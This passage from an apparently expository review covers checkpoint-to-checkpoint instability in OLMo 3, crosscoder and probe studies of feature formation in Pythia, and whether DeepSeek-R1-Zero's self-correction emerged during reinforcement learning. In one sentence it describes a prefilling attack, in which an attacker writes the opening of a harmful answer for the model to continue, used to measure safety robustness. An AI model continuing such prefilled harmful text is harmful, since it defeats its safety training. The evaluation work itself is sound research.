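All-or-nothing scoring makes benchmarks noisier. Heineman and colleagues replaced it with bits per byte, a continuous measure based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between models with the noise within a run, rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a programming test.

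The tests of Wen and colleagues could be especially vulnerable to small shifts in probability, because the score depends only on which of two answers gets the higher probability. A model that gave 51% to the correct answer and 49% to the tempting one on every question would score 100%, and a shift of two percentage points would take it to 0%. The team therefore also plotted the difference between the two probabilities, which in this example would move only from +0.02 to −0.02. The large reversals remained, so near-ties cannot be the main cause.

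Measuring probability can still make a change look more sudden than it is, as it could for copying in Pythia, so some of the sharp falls might look gradual on a logarithmic scale. But a gradual fall followed by a gradual recovery is still a reversal, which is the more important part of the claim.

Another possible explanation is the optimiser. Its updates can be slightly too large for the shape of the loss, so the weights bounce between the sides of a narrow valley while moving slowly along it. The model's behaviour might then depend on which side the weights were on when the checkpoint was saved. Wen and colleagues checked for this by loading an OLMo 3 checkpoint with its optimiser state and training it for one more step on randomly chosen text. The probabilities on their tests hardly changed, even at a learning rate of 0.01.

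That learning rate is about 17 times the highest one in the original run, which Ettinger and colleagues put at 0.0006. The experiment is good evidence that the model was not so fragile that any batch of text could make its score collapse. It is weaker evidence about the 2,400 steps between two checkpoints, because that many steps in unrelated directions would move the weights about 49 times as far as a single step (the square root of 2,400), and further if the steps tended to point the same way. Ordinary optimisation over hundreds of steps therefore remains a possible cause. A direct test would be to resume training from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens and test the model on the sums every hundred steps or so, which would also show how fast the score fell.

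### Averaging checkpoints

If the weights fluctuate around a central path, averaging several checkpoints should give a point closer to that path. Nishida and colleagues averaged the weights of up to 20 recent checkpoints. Scores became steadier as they averaged more checkpoints, and average performance improved in most categories. A majority vote among the separate checkpoints also helped on multiple-choice tasks, but it requires running every checkpoint.

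They explain the result with a short derivation. If the checkpoints are close together, the score L changes almost linearly between them, and the score of the averaged model is roughly the average of the separate scores:

L(average of θ₁ … θₙ) ≈ (L(θ₁) + … + L(θₙ)) ÷ n

Here θ₁ to θₙ are the weights at each checkpoint. A moving average cannot vary more in total than the scores it averages, so the curve becomes smoother.

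Wen and colleagues merged five consecutive checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B and tested the result on the successive-answer questions. The swings became smaller but did not disappear, which they take as evidence against the optimiser explanation. That conclusion calls for caution. Under the formula above, a merge of four checkpoints at 81% and one at 0% should score about 65%, so a smaller dip would remain whatever had caused the original one. Merging twenty checkpoints might have smoothed the curve further, and the experiment covered only one of the six tests.

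Averaging is also common in producing finished models. The Allen Institute for AI reports that it ran the second stage of OLMo 3 32B's training twice and merged the results, then merged the last four checkpoints of the final stage. The finished model's weights are therefore an average that no single training step produced.

Heineman and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of neighbouring checkpoints, which doesn't require merging them. On the average of 30 tasks, this raised how often small models' results correctly predicted which of two training datasets would suit a larger model, from 68.9% to 71.3%. Averaging is a sensible way to compare models, but it could mislead someone trying to find when an ability emerged. For example, the average of 81%, 0% and 81.7% is 54%, which is far from all three checkpoints' scores.

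### One behaviour at a time

Mode-hopping often affects some datasets and not others, although the term suggests that the whole model changes state. Wen and colleagues checked whether checkpoints that did badly on one dataset also did badly on others within the same test, and the correlations were usually low. With flipped labels, the correlation between two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, was 0.43. In a version published in May 2026, they reported a correlation below 0.1 between sentiment and topic classification.

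When the team had another model paraphrase the reviews, results on the original and paraphrased versions rose and fell closely together. Random measurement error is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would affect the two versions separately. The match also suggests that the reversals depend on the cues in a dataset. IMDB reviews are much longer than those in SST-2 and contain more words such as "happy" and "sad", which the team thinks may make the model more likely to give the memorised labels.

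Correlations were higher in larger models, but a checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B could still do well on one dataset and badly on another. The evidence therefore supports statements about particular tests, each with its own pattern of gains and losses, but not a statement as broad as "the model could generalise at 2.17 trillion tokens". Like some infant motor skills, these behaviours can come and go, so they may have several onsets, none of them sustained.

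The tests also differ in what counts as correct. The correct response to flipped labels is to follow the examples rather than the words' normal meanings, while the correct response to successive answers is to do the arithmetic and ignore a pattern that all 32 examples share. Continuing the count is a plausible reading of the arithmetic prompt, since the examples fit both rules equally well. The team built the questions to provoke a particular error, so the large swings they found may be rare in questions without two plausible, competing answers.

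### Two checkpoints after further training

The reversals would matter more if they affected what a model learned later. To test this, Wen and colleagues chose two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They trained both further in two ways.

The first was training on maths problems with worked reasoning, then testing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. The team had also tried reinforcement learning, but the model's written reasoning soon became very short. The second was general training on 49,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 about safety, followed by a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint scored 53% for robustness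 and the later one 21%.

These results are striking because a researcher would normally expect the later checkpoint to be the better starting point, but the evidence is limited. Even if the tests did not predict the outcome of later training, the checkpoint they favoured would win two independent comparisons a quarter of the time. On 450 questions, the difference between two GPQA scores of this size would have a standard error of about three points, so the 6.5-point gap is suggestive but not conclusive. The gap in robustness is much wider.

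The team then tried several more checkpoints from around the same period, plus the final ones from pretraining and the stage after it. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens still did best, although later ones did better on tasks similar to their training. This strengthens the case that the choice of checkpoint has lasting effects. Finding out whether the prompt tests can reliably identify the best checkpoint would require choosing many checkpoints in advance and repeating the further training for each.

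Existing measures of a network's internal complexity did not help identify good checkpoints. The team computed RankMe and several related quantities at every layer and chose whichever layer correlated best with success on 14 datasets. The average absolute correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, while a random measure treated the same way reached 0.4. RankMe could correlate positively with success at one layer and negatively at another, which adds to doubts about using it as an early sign of a capability.

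### Circuits, computations and capacity

Wen and colleagues suggest that because a model has limited capacity, circuits that generalise compete with shallow ones formed early in training. The text in each stretch of training may then determine which circuits prevail. This would explain why larger models generalise more often and why the shallow behaviour can return after a long absence. The explanation is a conjecture, and the team has not identified the competing circuits.

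The May 2026 abstract described the modes as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits" and stated that the data "decides" which circuits win. The September abstract refers to different computations and says that the data "may decide", although the introduction still uses the stronger wording. The caution is justified because the evidence consists of answers to prompts, and one circuit whose output varied in strength could produce the same answers as two circuits that alternated. Patching, which Baherwani and colleagues used on Pythia, could help. Copying attention patterns from the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens into the one at 2.19 trillion would show whether a few heads were enough to restore the correct answers.

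Some direct evidence indicates that the data matters. The team took an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 3 32B and continued its pretraining on three selections of the original text. With a random selection, the score on the successive sums kept fluctuating. With text from parts of the original run that had favoured the pattern, the model settled on the pattern, and with text from parts that had favoured arithmetic, it settled on arithmetic. The experiment used one test and one starting point, and the team calls it preliminary, but it does show that the instability can occur without the original run's exact sequence of text.

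This effect of the data is puzzling because the original text was randomly shuffled. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains about 20 million documents. If 1% of all documents were of a certain type, such a stretch would include about 200,000 of them, and chance would typically change that number by only about 450, or 0.2%. Neighbouring stretches should therefore contain nearly the same mixture of text. Two explanations are possible, and neither requires a shortage of capacity. Either the model is very sensitive to small differences that build up over many steps, or the effect comes from unusual documents that nobody has yet identified.

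The other major limitation is that each model was trained only once. The four random seeds changed only the worked examples in the prompts. A second training run of OLMo 3 32B might show the same kind of reversals at different points in training or on different tests.

### How easily a few checkpoints miss a dip

Suppose that a dip lasts for L tokens and the checkpoints are D tokens apart, with D larger than L. If the dip is equally likely to start anywhere between two checkpoints, the chance that one of them falls inside it is

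P = L ÷ D

The dip at 2.19 trillion tokens lasted less than 40 billion tokens, so a study with checkpoints 200 billion tokens apart would catch a dip that short at most 20% of the time. Many studies space their checkpoints further apart. *How2Everything* (2026), which tests how well models write practical instructions, scored eight pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. The later ones were about 116,000 steps apart, and the score rose at every checkpoint, from 6.2 to 31.0. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) used six checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B.

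| Checkpoints | Tokens between them | Highest chance of catching a dip shorter than 40 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | About 210 billion | 19% |
| OLMo 2 7B in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* | 424 billion to 1,346 billion | 9% to 3% |
| Later OLMo 3 checkpoints in *How2Everything* | About 970 billion | 4% |

Neither study was designed to find dips, and the skills they measured may not have dipped. But a smooth rise across eight checkpoints is not evidence that a skill was stable between them.

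A model may also go through many dips, which makes it easier to catch at least one. If it spends 10% of its training in them, six randomly chosen checkpoints will all miss them 53% of the time (0.9^6). It takes 29 checkpoints to have a 95% chance of hitting one. Even then, the researcher would probably see a single failure surrounded by successes and might dismiss it as a faulty measurement. If the failure came at the last checkpoint, it would look as though the model had never learned the skill.

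The closely spaced OLMo 3 checkpoints can miss short dips too. They are 20 billion tokens apart, so a dip lasting 2 billion tokens would fall between checkpoints nine times out of ten. There may therefore be more reversals than the published curves show.

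## Tracking internal features of Pythia across checkpoints

Wen and colleagues showed that OLMo 3's answers kept changing, but not what changed inside the model. To find out, researchers have to follow one part of a network's internal activity from checkpoint to checkpoint. It is hard to be sure they are following the same part each time, because training can change every weight at every step and a saved copy has no labels for what its numbers represent. Nanda and colleagues could compute restricted loss because they had worked out which waves their small network used, but nobody has an equivalent list for a language model.

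### Why separate dictionaries are hard to match

For each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers called activations (768 of them in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model). Many researchers assume that a concept such as "plural noun" corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern across all these numbers, and that the activations for one token are roughly the sum of a few such patterns, which they call features.

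A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network used to find features in a model's activations. Its encoder converts the activations into a strength for each of many thousands of features, and nearly all of these strengths are zero. Its decoder has a direction for each feature, and the set of directions is called the dictionary. The decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each strength by its feature's direction and adding up the results.

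Training a dictionary on every checkpoint and finding the first one that contains a feature is an unreliable way to date that feature, because dictionaries can differ even when the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, different seeds shared only 30% of their features. A feature's absence from an earlier checkpoint's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked it.

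Later work makes the problem look less severe. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that the features that reappear across seeds account for most of the reconstruction of the activations. The unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms, and each matters little. It may therefore be possible to match important features. But a feature is probably weak when it first forms, so matching could easily fail around then.

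### One dictionary for all the checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary from several checkpoints at once. Researchers first used crosscoders to compare layers and finished models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted them to training. Their method works as follows:

1. They run the same text through every checkpoint θ and record the activations aθ(x) for each token x at one layer.
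2. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together and sets weak values to zero, which gives one shared list of feature strengths:
   f(x) = σ(Σθ Wencθ aθ(x) + benc)
3. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared strengths:
   âθ(x) = Wdecθ f(x) + bdecθ
4. Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders to minimise
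   Σθ ‖aθ(x) − âθ(x)‖² + λ Σθ Σi Ω(fi(x) · ‖Wdec,iθ‖)

σ is the function that removes weak values, and the b terms are constants that the crosscoder also learns. The first part of the loss measures how badly the crosscoder rebuilds the activations. The second part penalizes every feature i in use at every checkpoint, where λ sets the size of the penalty and Ω acts roughly as a count. ‖Wdec,iθ‖ is the decoder norm, the length of the feature's direction vector at that checkpoint. Without this norm, training could lower the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and all the vectors long.

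If a feature doesn't help to rebuild an early checkpoint, the cheapest solution is a vector close to zero there. The decoder norm therefore traces the feature's growth. Suppose that a model has only two activations, and that an invented feature for plural nouns has strength 2 on the word "dogs":

| Checkpoint | Decoder vector | Norm | Added to the activations for "dogs" | Share of maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
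| Step 512 | (0.0, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.0, 0.2) | 5% |
| Step 1,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | (1.2, 1.6) | 50% |
| Step 10,000 | (1.6, 1.2) | 2.0 | (3.2, 2.4) | 100% |
| Step 143,000 | (1.5, 0.0) | 1.5 | (3.0, 0.0) | 75% |

If onset is defined as reaching half the maximum, it occurs after step 512 and no later than step 1,000. The vector also turns by 53 degrees between step 1,000 and the end of training. Measuring along the final direction at step 1,000 would therefore capture only 60% of the feature's strength, but the crosscoder keeps both vectors under the same index.

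Only the shape of this curve is meaningful. Doubling all of a feature's norms and halving its strengths would reconstruct the same activations, so comparing two features' norms can't show which is stronger.

To check that the norm is a fair measure, Ge and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. Classifier error fell as the norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87 across the features of a 6,144-feature crosscoder. Because the classifiers' labels came from the crosscoder, this shows that the norm tracks how easy a feature is to detect, but not that the crosscoder found the right features.

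The encoder combines activations from all the checkpoints, including the last, so a crosscoder can be used to date features only after the run ends. Like restricted loss, it can't be used to warn of changes during a run.

### What formed around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. The last eight were about 13,700 steps, or 29 billion tokens, apart.

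They did not use all 154 checkpoints because the crosscoder would have been too large. Their largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. With an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 checkpoints, it had about 4.8 billion weights, 30 times as many as the small Pythia model they were studying. Using every checkpoint would have taken about 23 billion.

The features fell into two broad groups. Initialisation features were already present in the untrained network. They dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various times after that. Some grew abruptly and others gradually.

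Most emergent features were present, meaning their norm exceeded a fixed threshold, at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present in at least 20 of those 21 to pass 60%. It could still have disappeared for a while between two later checkpoints.

Most emergent features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, becoming almost perpendicular to their earlier directions, and then turned slowly. Some of the sharp change may be noise, because the team's design leaves inactive features with a small norm instead of zero, and the direction of a very short vector may not mean much.

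More complex features tended to form later. The team had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between this rating and the step at which a feature peaked was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the larger model, the team used simple rules to identify features of known types. Features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a pair of tokens starts to repeat, and features tied to a particular context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

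From these results, Ge and colleagues propose that pretraining has two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions quickly approached these frequencies, and its loss came close to the lowest value achievable from them alone. In the feature learning phase that follows, the model forms the emergent features. This timing is consistent with Fehlauer and colleagues' result that Pythia models began to use context after about step 256.

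The team also measured how much room each feature has to itself:

Di = ‖Wi‖² ÷ Σj (Ŵi · Wj)²

Wi is the feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint, and Ŵi is the same vector scaled to length 1. Di is 1 if no other feature shares any of the feature's direction, and ½ if one other feature of equal norm shares that direction. The sum of Di over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the 768 available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues think that the initialisation features were compressed to make space for new ones.

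Two more seeds of the 160-million-parameter model and a GPT-2 model trained at Stanford had the same turning point. In all the Pythia runs, though, the checkpoints on either side of step 1,000 are at steps 512 and 2,000, so the change could be hundreds of steps from 1,000. The runs also share a learning-rate schedule, in which the rate stops rising at step 1,430, and this could have affected the timing.

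### Linking features to a task

A feature can exist without affecting what the model does. Ge and colleagues therefore tested which ones mattered for choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject had the other number, and scored each feature by

[fi(x) − fi(x̃)] × ∂m ÷ ∂fi

The first factor is how much the feature's strength differs between the original x and the altered sentence x̃. The second is how strongly a small change in the feature affects m, the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. The product is an estimate, so the team also ran ablations, removing the top features in one test and everything else in another. At checkpoints throughout training, a few tens of features were enough to destroy or restore performance, while random features had far less effect.

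These tests give good evidence that the features matter for this task. On the task of choosing which of two named people receives something, removing the top features badly hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it, so they were necessary there but not sufficient. The team also ranked features by their average score over all 32 checkpoints, so a feature that mattered only briefly could rank very low.

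Features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark phrases such as "near the desk". The largest contributor then shifted among three of these phrase features. Xu saw something similar with induction heads, where the ability persisted while the components behind it changed.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made the same kind of comparison with far fewer checkpoints. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets from three models with about a billion parameters, including Pythia 1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. To see when a feature mattered, they estimated how much removing it would hurt subject–verb agreement at each checkpoint, and divided each effect by the total:

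RelIE = |effect at this checkpoint| ÷ Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

A feature for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 across three checkpoints, so nearly all its influence came at the last one. The model was about as accurate at 4 billion tokens as at 286 billion, but the features behind that accuracy kept changing, often from detectors of individual word fragments to detectors of broader grammatical categories. The multilingual model BLOOM also came to share more features between languages, especially languages written in Latin script.

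Three checkpoints are enough to establish this order, but too few to date most changes precisely. The preposition feature could have become important at any point between 4 and 286 billion tokens, which is almost 99% of the run. Another feature, for the word fragment "man", scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three checkpoints. It may have lost its role and regained it, or a different feature may have taken over that role at the middle checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions can depend on which checkpoints they chose. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also uses crosscoders, to follow features as a model learns one task after another.

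### When an old feature looks new

The penalty that keeps a dictionary sparse can create a false onset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways this happens in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They compared the base model Gemma 2 2B with its chat version rather than checkpoints of one pretraining run, but the mathematics is the same.

They call one effect complete shrinkage. The usual L1 penalty grows in proportion to a feature's contribution, so it can push a weak contribution all the way to zero. In the simplest case, a feature with true size a and penalty λ ends up with size a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature that grows steadily from the beginning would look like this:

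| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Size in the crosscoder | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.5 |

The feature was there all along, but it seems to appear at the third checkpoint.

The other effect is latent decoupling, in which the earlier model has the concept but the crosscoder reconstructs it in that model from a different combination of features. The later model's feature for the concept then has a norm near zero in the earlier model, so it looks new.

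Minder and colleagues test for both by finding the multiple of a supposedly new feature that best fits the earlier model's activations, then dividing it by the best multiple for the later model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is new, and one near 1 means it was equally present before. Most of the 3,176 features that an L1 crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed a version of this test. A crosscoder that replaced the L1 penalty with a rule keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch largely avoided the problem.

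This matters for both studies of pretraining. Bayazit and colleagues give an L1-type loss. RelIE doesn't remove the problem, because a feature whose vector has shrunk to zero at one checkpoint also has no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues use a tanh-based penalty, which levels off for strong features and so shrinks them less. But for very weak contributions, tanh is almost a straight line and behaves like L1. A feature's contributions are that weak when it starts to form, so the measured onsets could be somewhat late. Running Minder and colleagues' test on these crosscoders would show by how much.

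Ge and colleagues found a case that resembles decoupling. Three features in their largest dictionary responded to long passages of repeated text, but each existed only during a separate stretch of training. After step 2,000, almost exactly one feature for this concept was active at any checkpoint, so the model had the concept throughout. Someone who followed only the last of the three would conclude that the model learned the concept much later than it did. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. The team describes such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often.

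Splitting might also help explain why induction features seemed to arise so late, even though Pythia's copying score had already jumped between steps 512 and 1,000. Alternatively, the team's rule may pick out specialised features that build on the general copying mechanism. In either case, the step at which an induction feature appears is a poor guide to when the model learned to copy.

The choice of checkpoints also causes errors. A feature that forms and vanishes between two checkpoints is missed, like a short dip in OLMo 3's scores, and one that lasts 2,000 steps would usually fall between checkpoints 13,700 steps apart. The starting checkpoint matters too. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied a crosscoder to the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activations into a score for every possible token. In Pythia 1B, 24% of the features peaked early and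 decayed, but that share fell to 0.02% when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

### What a probe can and cannot date

Linear probes avoid the matching problem because researchers choose the label that a probe predicts, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and that label means the same thing at every checkpoint. But a probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, whereas a crosscoder can find unexpected features.

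A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, because the network's activations contain some information about the words it has read. He et al. therefore tested probes on the untrained network, on the words of the prompt alone and on random numbers.

With these controls, they found that by step 512 a probe could read subject number almost perfectly from the last activations of Pythia 6.9B, while the model's own choice between verbs such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. This complicates the idea that features form only after the statistical phase. The information was available before most of Ge and colleagues' features began to form in the same model. However, their crosscoder covered a middle layer, and the information may not yet have been in the sparse form that a crosscoder detects.

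The gap arises because a probe can use whichever direction in the activations best separates singular from plural, while the model can use only the directions that its readout assigns to the two verbs. The readout is still being learned too, and in Pythia it changed most between steps 512 and about 1,600.

To test whether the readout affects the timing, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters, changing only how fast the readout learned, and checked whether the models could tell how common the next token would be. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 with the slowest readout and by step 1,024 in the other runs. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the experiment suggests that an early onset measured from a model's answers can partly reflect when the model learned to express something it already represented.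 A continuous score would not remove this delay, because it also depends on the readout. Halving the learning-rate warmup did not change when the readout's features typically peaked, which is modest evidence that the warmup schedule does not set the timing of such changes.

The opposite error is to treat a successful probe as proof that the model uses the information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) criticises earlier studies for assuming that changes in a probe's accuracy directly reflect what the model is learning. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) sets out a more demanding test and applies it to seven models. At each checkpoint, it passes only selected parts of the activations through the rest of the network. It then compares whether a classifier can still read the information with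 whether the model still behaves as before.

A probe's onset is therefore best treated as the checkpoint by which the information was available. Showing that the model used the information requires an intervention, such as an ablation, at the same checkpoint.

### Three components instead of two

The spacing of checkpoints can change both when an internal change seems to happen and how many parts it seems to have. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) measured this in a small one-layer transformer that learned to copy the token after a repeated one. Honarvar subtracts each checkpoint's weights from the next checkpoint's, then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the weights moved, called modes. Honarvar then estimates how much each mode changed the model's outputs and counts the fewest modes that together account for 90% of the total effect.

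With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, the average was 2.0 modes. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, it was 3.0.

This can happen because two checkpoints show only the net change in the weights between them. Similarly, if someone walks north and then east, a record of only the start and end points shows a single diagonal line. The number of modes can never exceed the number of intervals between checkpoints, so two checkpoints always give exactly one mode.

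The increase is modest compared with the variation between runs. Across five runs that differed only in their initial weights, the count ranged from 2 to 5. The five leading modes also reproduced nearly all of the change in output at every spacing, although their directions shifted. For a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, Honarvar found that 13 of 50 modes reached the 90% level, but that analysis used 51 checkpoints, which limited it to 50 modes. Honarvar does not claim that any of these counts would stay the same if training were recorded more often.

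Modes describe how the weights move, while crosscoder features describe activations, so these figures can't correct the crosscoder results. Ge and colleagues checked their results by training a crosscoder on every other checkpoint, 16 instead of 32. The overall pattern of growth and decay looked almost the same, with less detail. This supports the broad two-phase picture but doesn't show whether individual features kept the same onset. Checking this would require matching features between two separately trained crosscoders, the kind of problem crosscoders were meant to avoid.

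## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the origin of its self-correction

Researchers need tools such as crosscoders to study how a model solves problems during pretraining, because the run leaves no readable trace of this. During reinforcement learning, the model writes out its working on thousands of problems, and researchers can read it. The best-known claim based on such a record comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to check and correct its own work during reinforcement learning, with a sudden change late in the run, which the paper called an "aha moment". Later studies suggest that the model had learned to do some of this before the run began.

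### A written record of every attempt

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek gave it no worked examples to imitate before reinforcement learning. (The better-known DeepSeek-R1 did first train on thousands of examples that included reflection and checking, so its self-correction is no evidence on this question.) Training repeated the following cycle:

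1. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with its reasoning first and its final answer last.
2. A program rewarded each answer for being correct, for example by comparing it with a known solution, and for following the required layout.
3. The training method, GRPO, turned each reward r into an advantage, which compares the answer with the other answers to the same question:
   A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards
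4. The update made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If only one of the 16 answers to a hard question is correct, and the rewards differ only for correctness, the correct answer gets an advantage of 3.87 and each of the others gets −0.26. If the correct answer contains "let me check that", the update makes those words more likely, whether or not the checking helped.

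Each step used 512 answers to 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. It wrote 8,192 answers at a time, and DeepSeek then made 16 updates from them. These answers therefore show the model's behaviour at 650 points in the run, while checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would show it at about ten. They also show which strategy the model used on each problem, much as developmental psychologists record children's strategies trial by trial.

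### What DeepSeek counted

To measure self-correction, Guo and colleagues asked three experts to choose words that suggest reflection. The final list was "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The number of these words rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its starting level.

"Wait", by contrast, was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent, with sharp spikes, after step 8,000. The team concluded that the model learned different forms of reflection at particular stages. They also printed an answer in which an intermediate version of the model, partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, writes "wait" three times, calls this an "aha moment" and starts over. Over the whole run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school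 students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The counts are hard to interpret because the answers also became much longer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inherited, Not Invented* that DeepSeek did not adjust for length. If a typical answer grew from 1,000 tokens with two reflective words to 6,000 tokens with twelve, the count would rise sixfold while the rate per token stayed the same. Several words on the list, such as "but" and "however", are common in any long piece of writing.

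A change in the training settings may also have contributed to the sudden rise of "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the team says that this made both accuracy and length jump. An answer that reaches the limit usually breaks off before giving a result, so it gets no reward for correctness. Stopping to reconsider therefore became less risky just as "wait" became frequent. The change cannot explain the occasional uses between steps 4,000 and 7,000, but it could explain much of the jump. Plotting the rate of "wait" per 1,000 tokens for each batch of answers between steps 8,000 and 8,400 would show whether the rise began before or after the limit was doubled.

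The training formula itself can make answers longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual form of GRPO divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a penalty of 0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but 0.00025 if it has 4,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not show this division, so it is unclear how much the bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

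### The model the run started from

Reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model, so a behaviour that first appears in the log may be one that the pretrained model already used, but too rarely for anyone to notice. The only way to check is to test the pretrained model on the same kind of question.

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics questions with the same instructions that DeepSeek-R1-Zero received, then searched the answers for self-reflection using keywords and a language model. They found a fair amount, including an answer about Pascal's triangle in which the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested also showed some self-reflection.

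DeepSeek-V3-Base could already produce self-correcting text, including the word "wait", before the run began, so the first instance did not originate in the run. Guo and colleagues give a likely reason in an appendix. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and so a significant amount of written reasoning. Some of the web pages in it also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

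Liu and colleagues then gave the same questions to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It reflected more often than the base model, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The accuracy result is only weak evidence that reflection was useless. A model is likely to reconsider more often on hard questions, which it also gets wrong more often, so answers with reflection could be less accurate even if reflecting helped.

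A second challenge is that the change may not have been sudden. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Over the first 1,800 steps, words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common, with no jump. The model already showed some reflection and verification by step 10, and the team concluded that there was probably no sudden "aha moment".

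Unlike DeepSeek's run, theirs started from a Qwen2.5 model that had already learned to follow instructions, so a behaviour visible by step 10 very probably came from that earlier training. Their model was also about a hundredth of the size of DeepSeek's. The experiment shows that self-correction can grow smoothly during reinforcement learning, but not that it grew this way in DeepSeek's run.

### Tracing "wait" through earlier training

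Kou and colleagues looked for the origin of the word "wait." They tested 120 models that had finished various kinds of training, plus checkpoints from several runs, on problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They counted every form of "wait" per 1,000 tokens to adjust for response length. They treated a model as lacking the word if its rate was below 0.05, or one use in 20,000 tokens.

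Eighteen of the runs applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that lacked the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs. In contrast, 13 of 14 models that lacked the word learned it when developers trained them on written reasoning from other models. The table gives examples.

| Model and training | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
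|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, reinforcement learning | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8% → 91.4% |
| General-Reasoner 4B, reinforcement learning | under 0.01 → 0.29 | 71.2% → 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | under 0.01 → 3.25 | 35.8% → 89.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |

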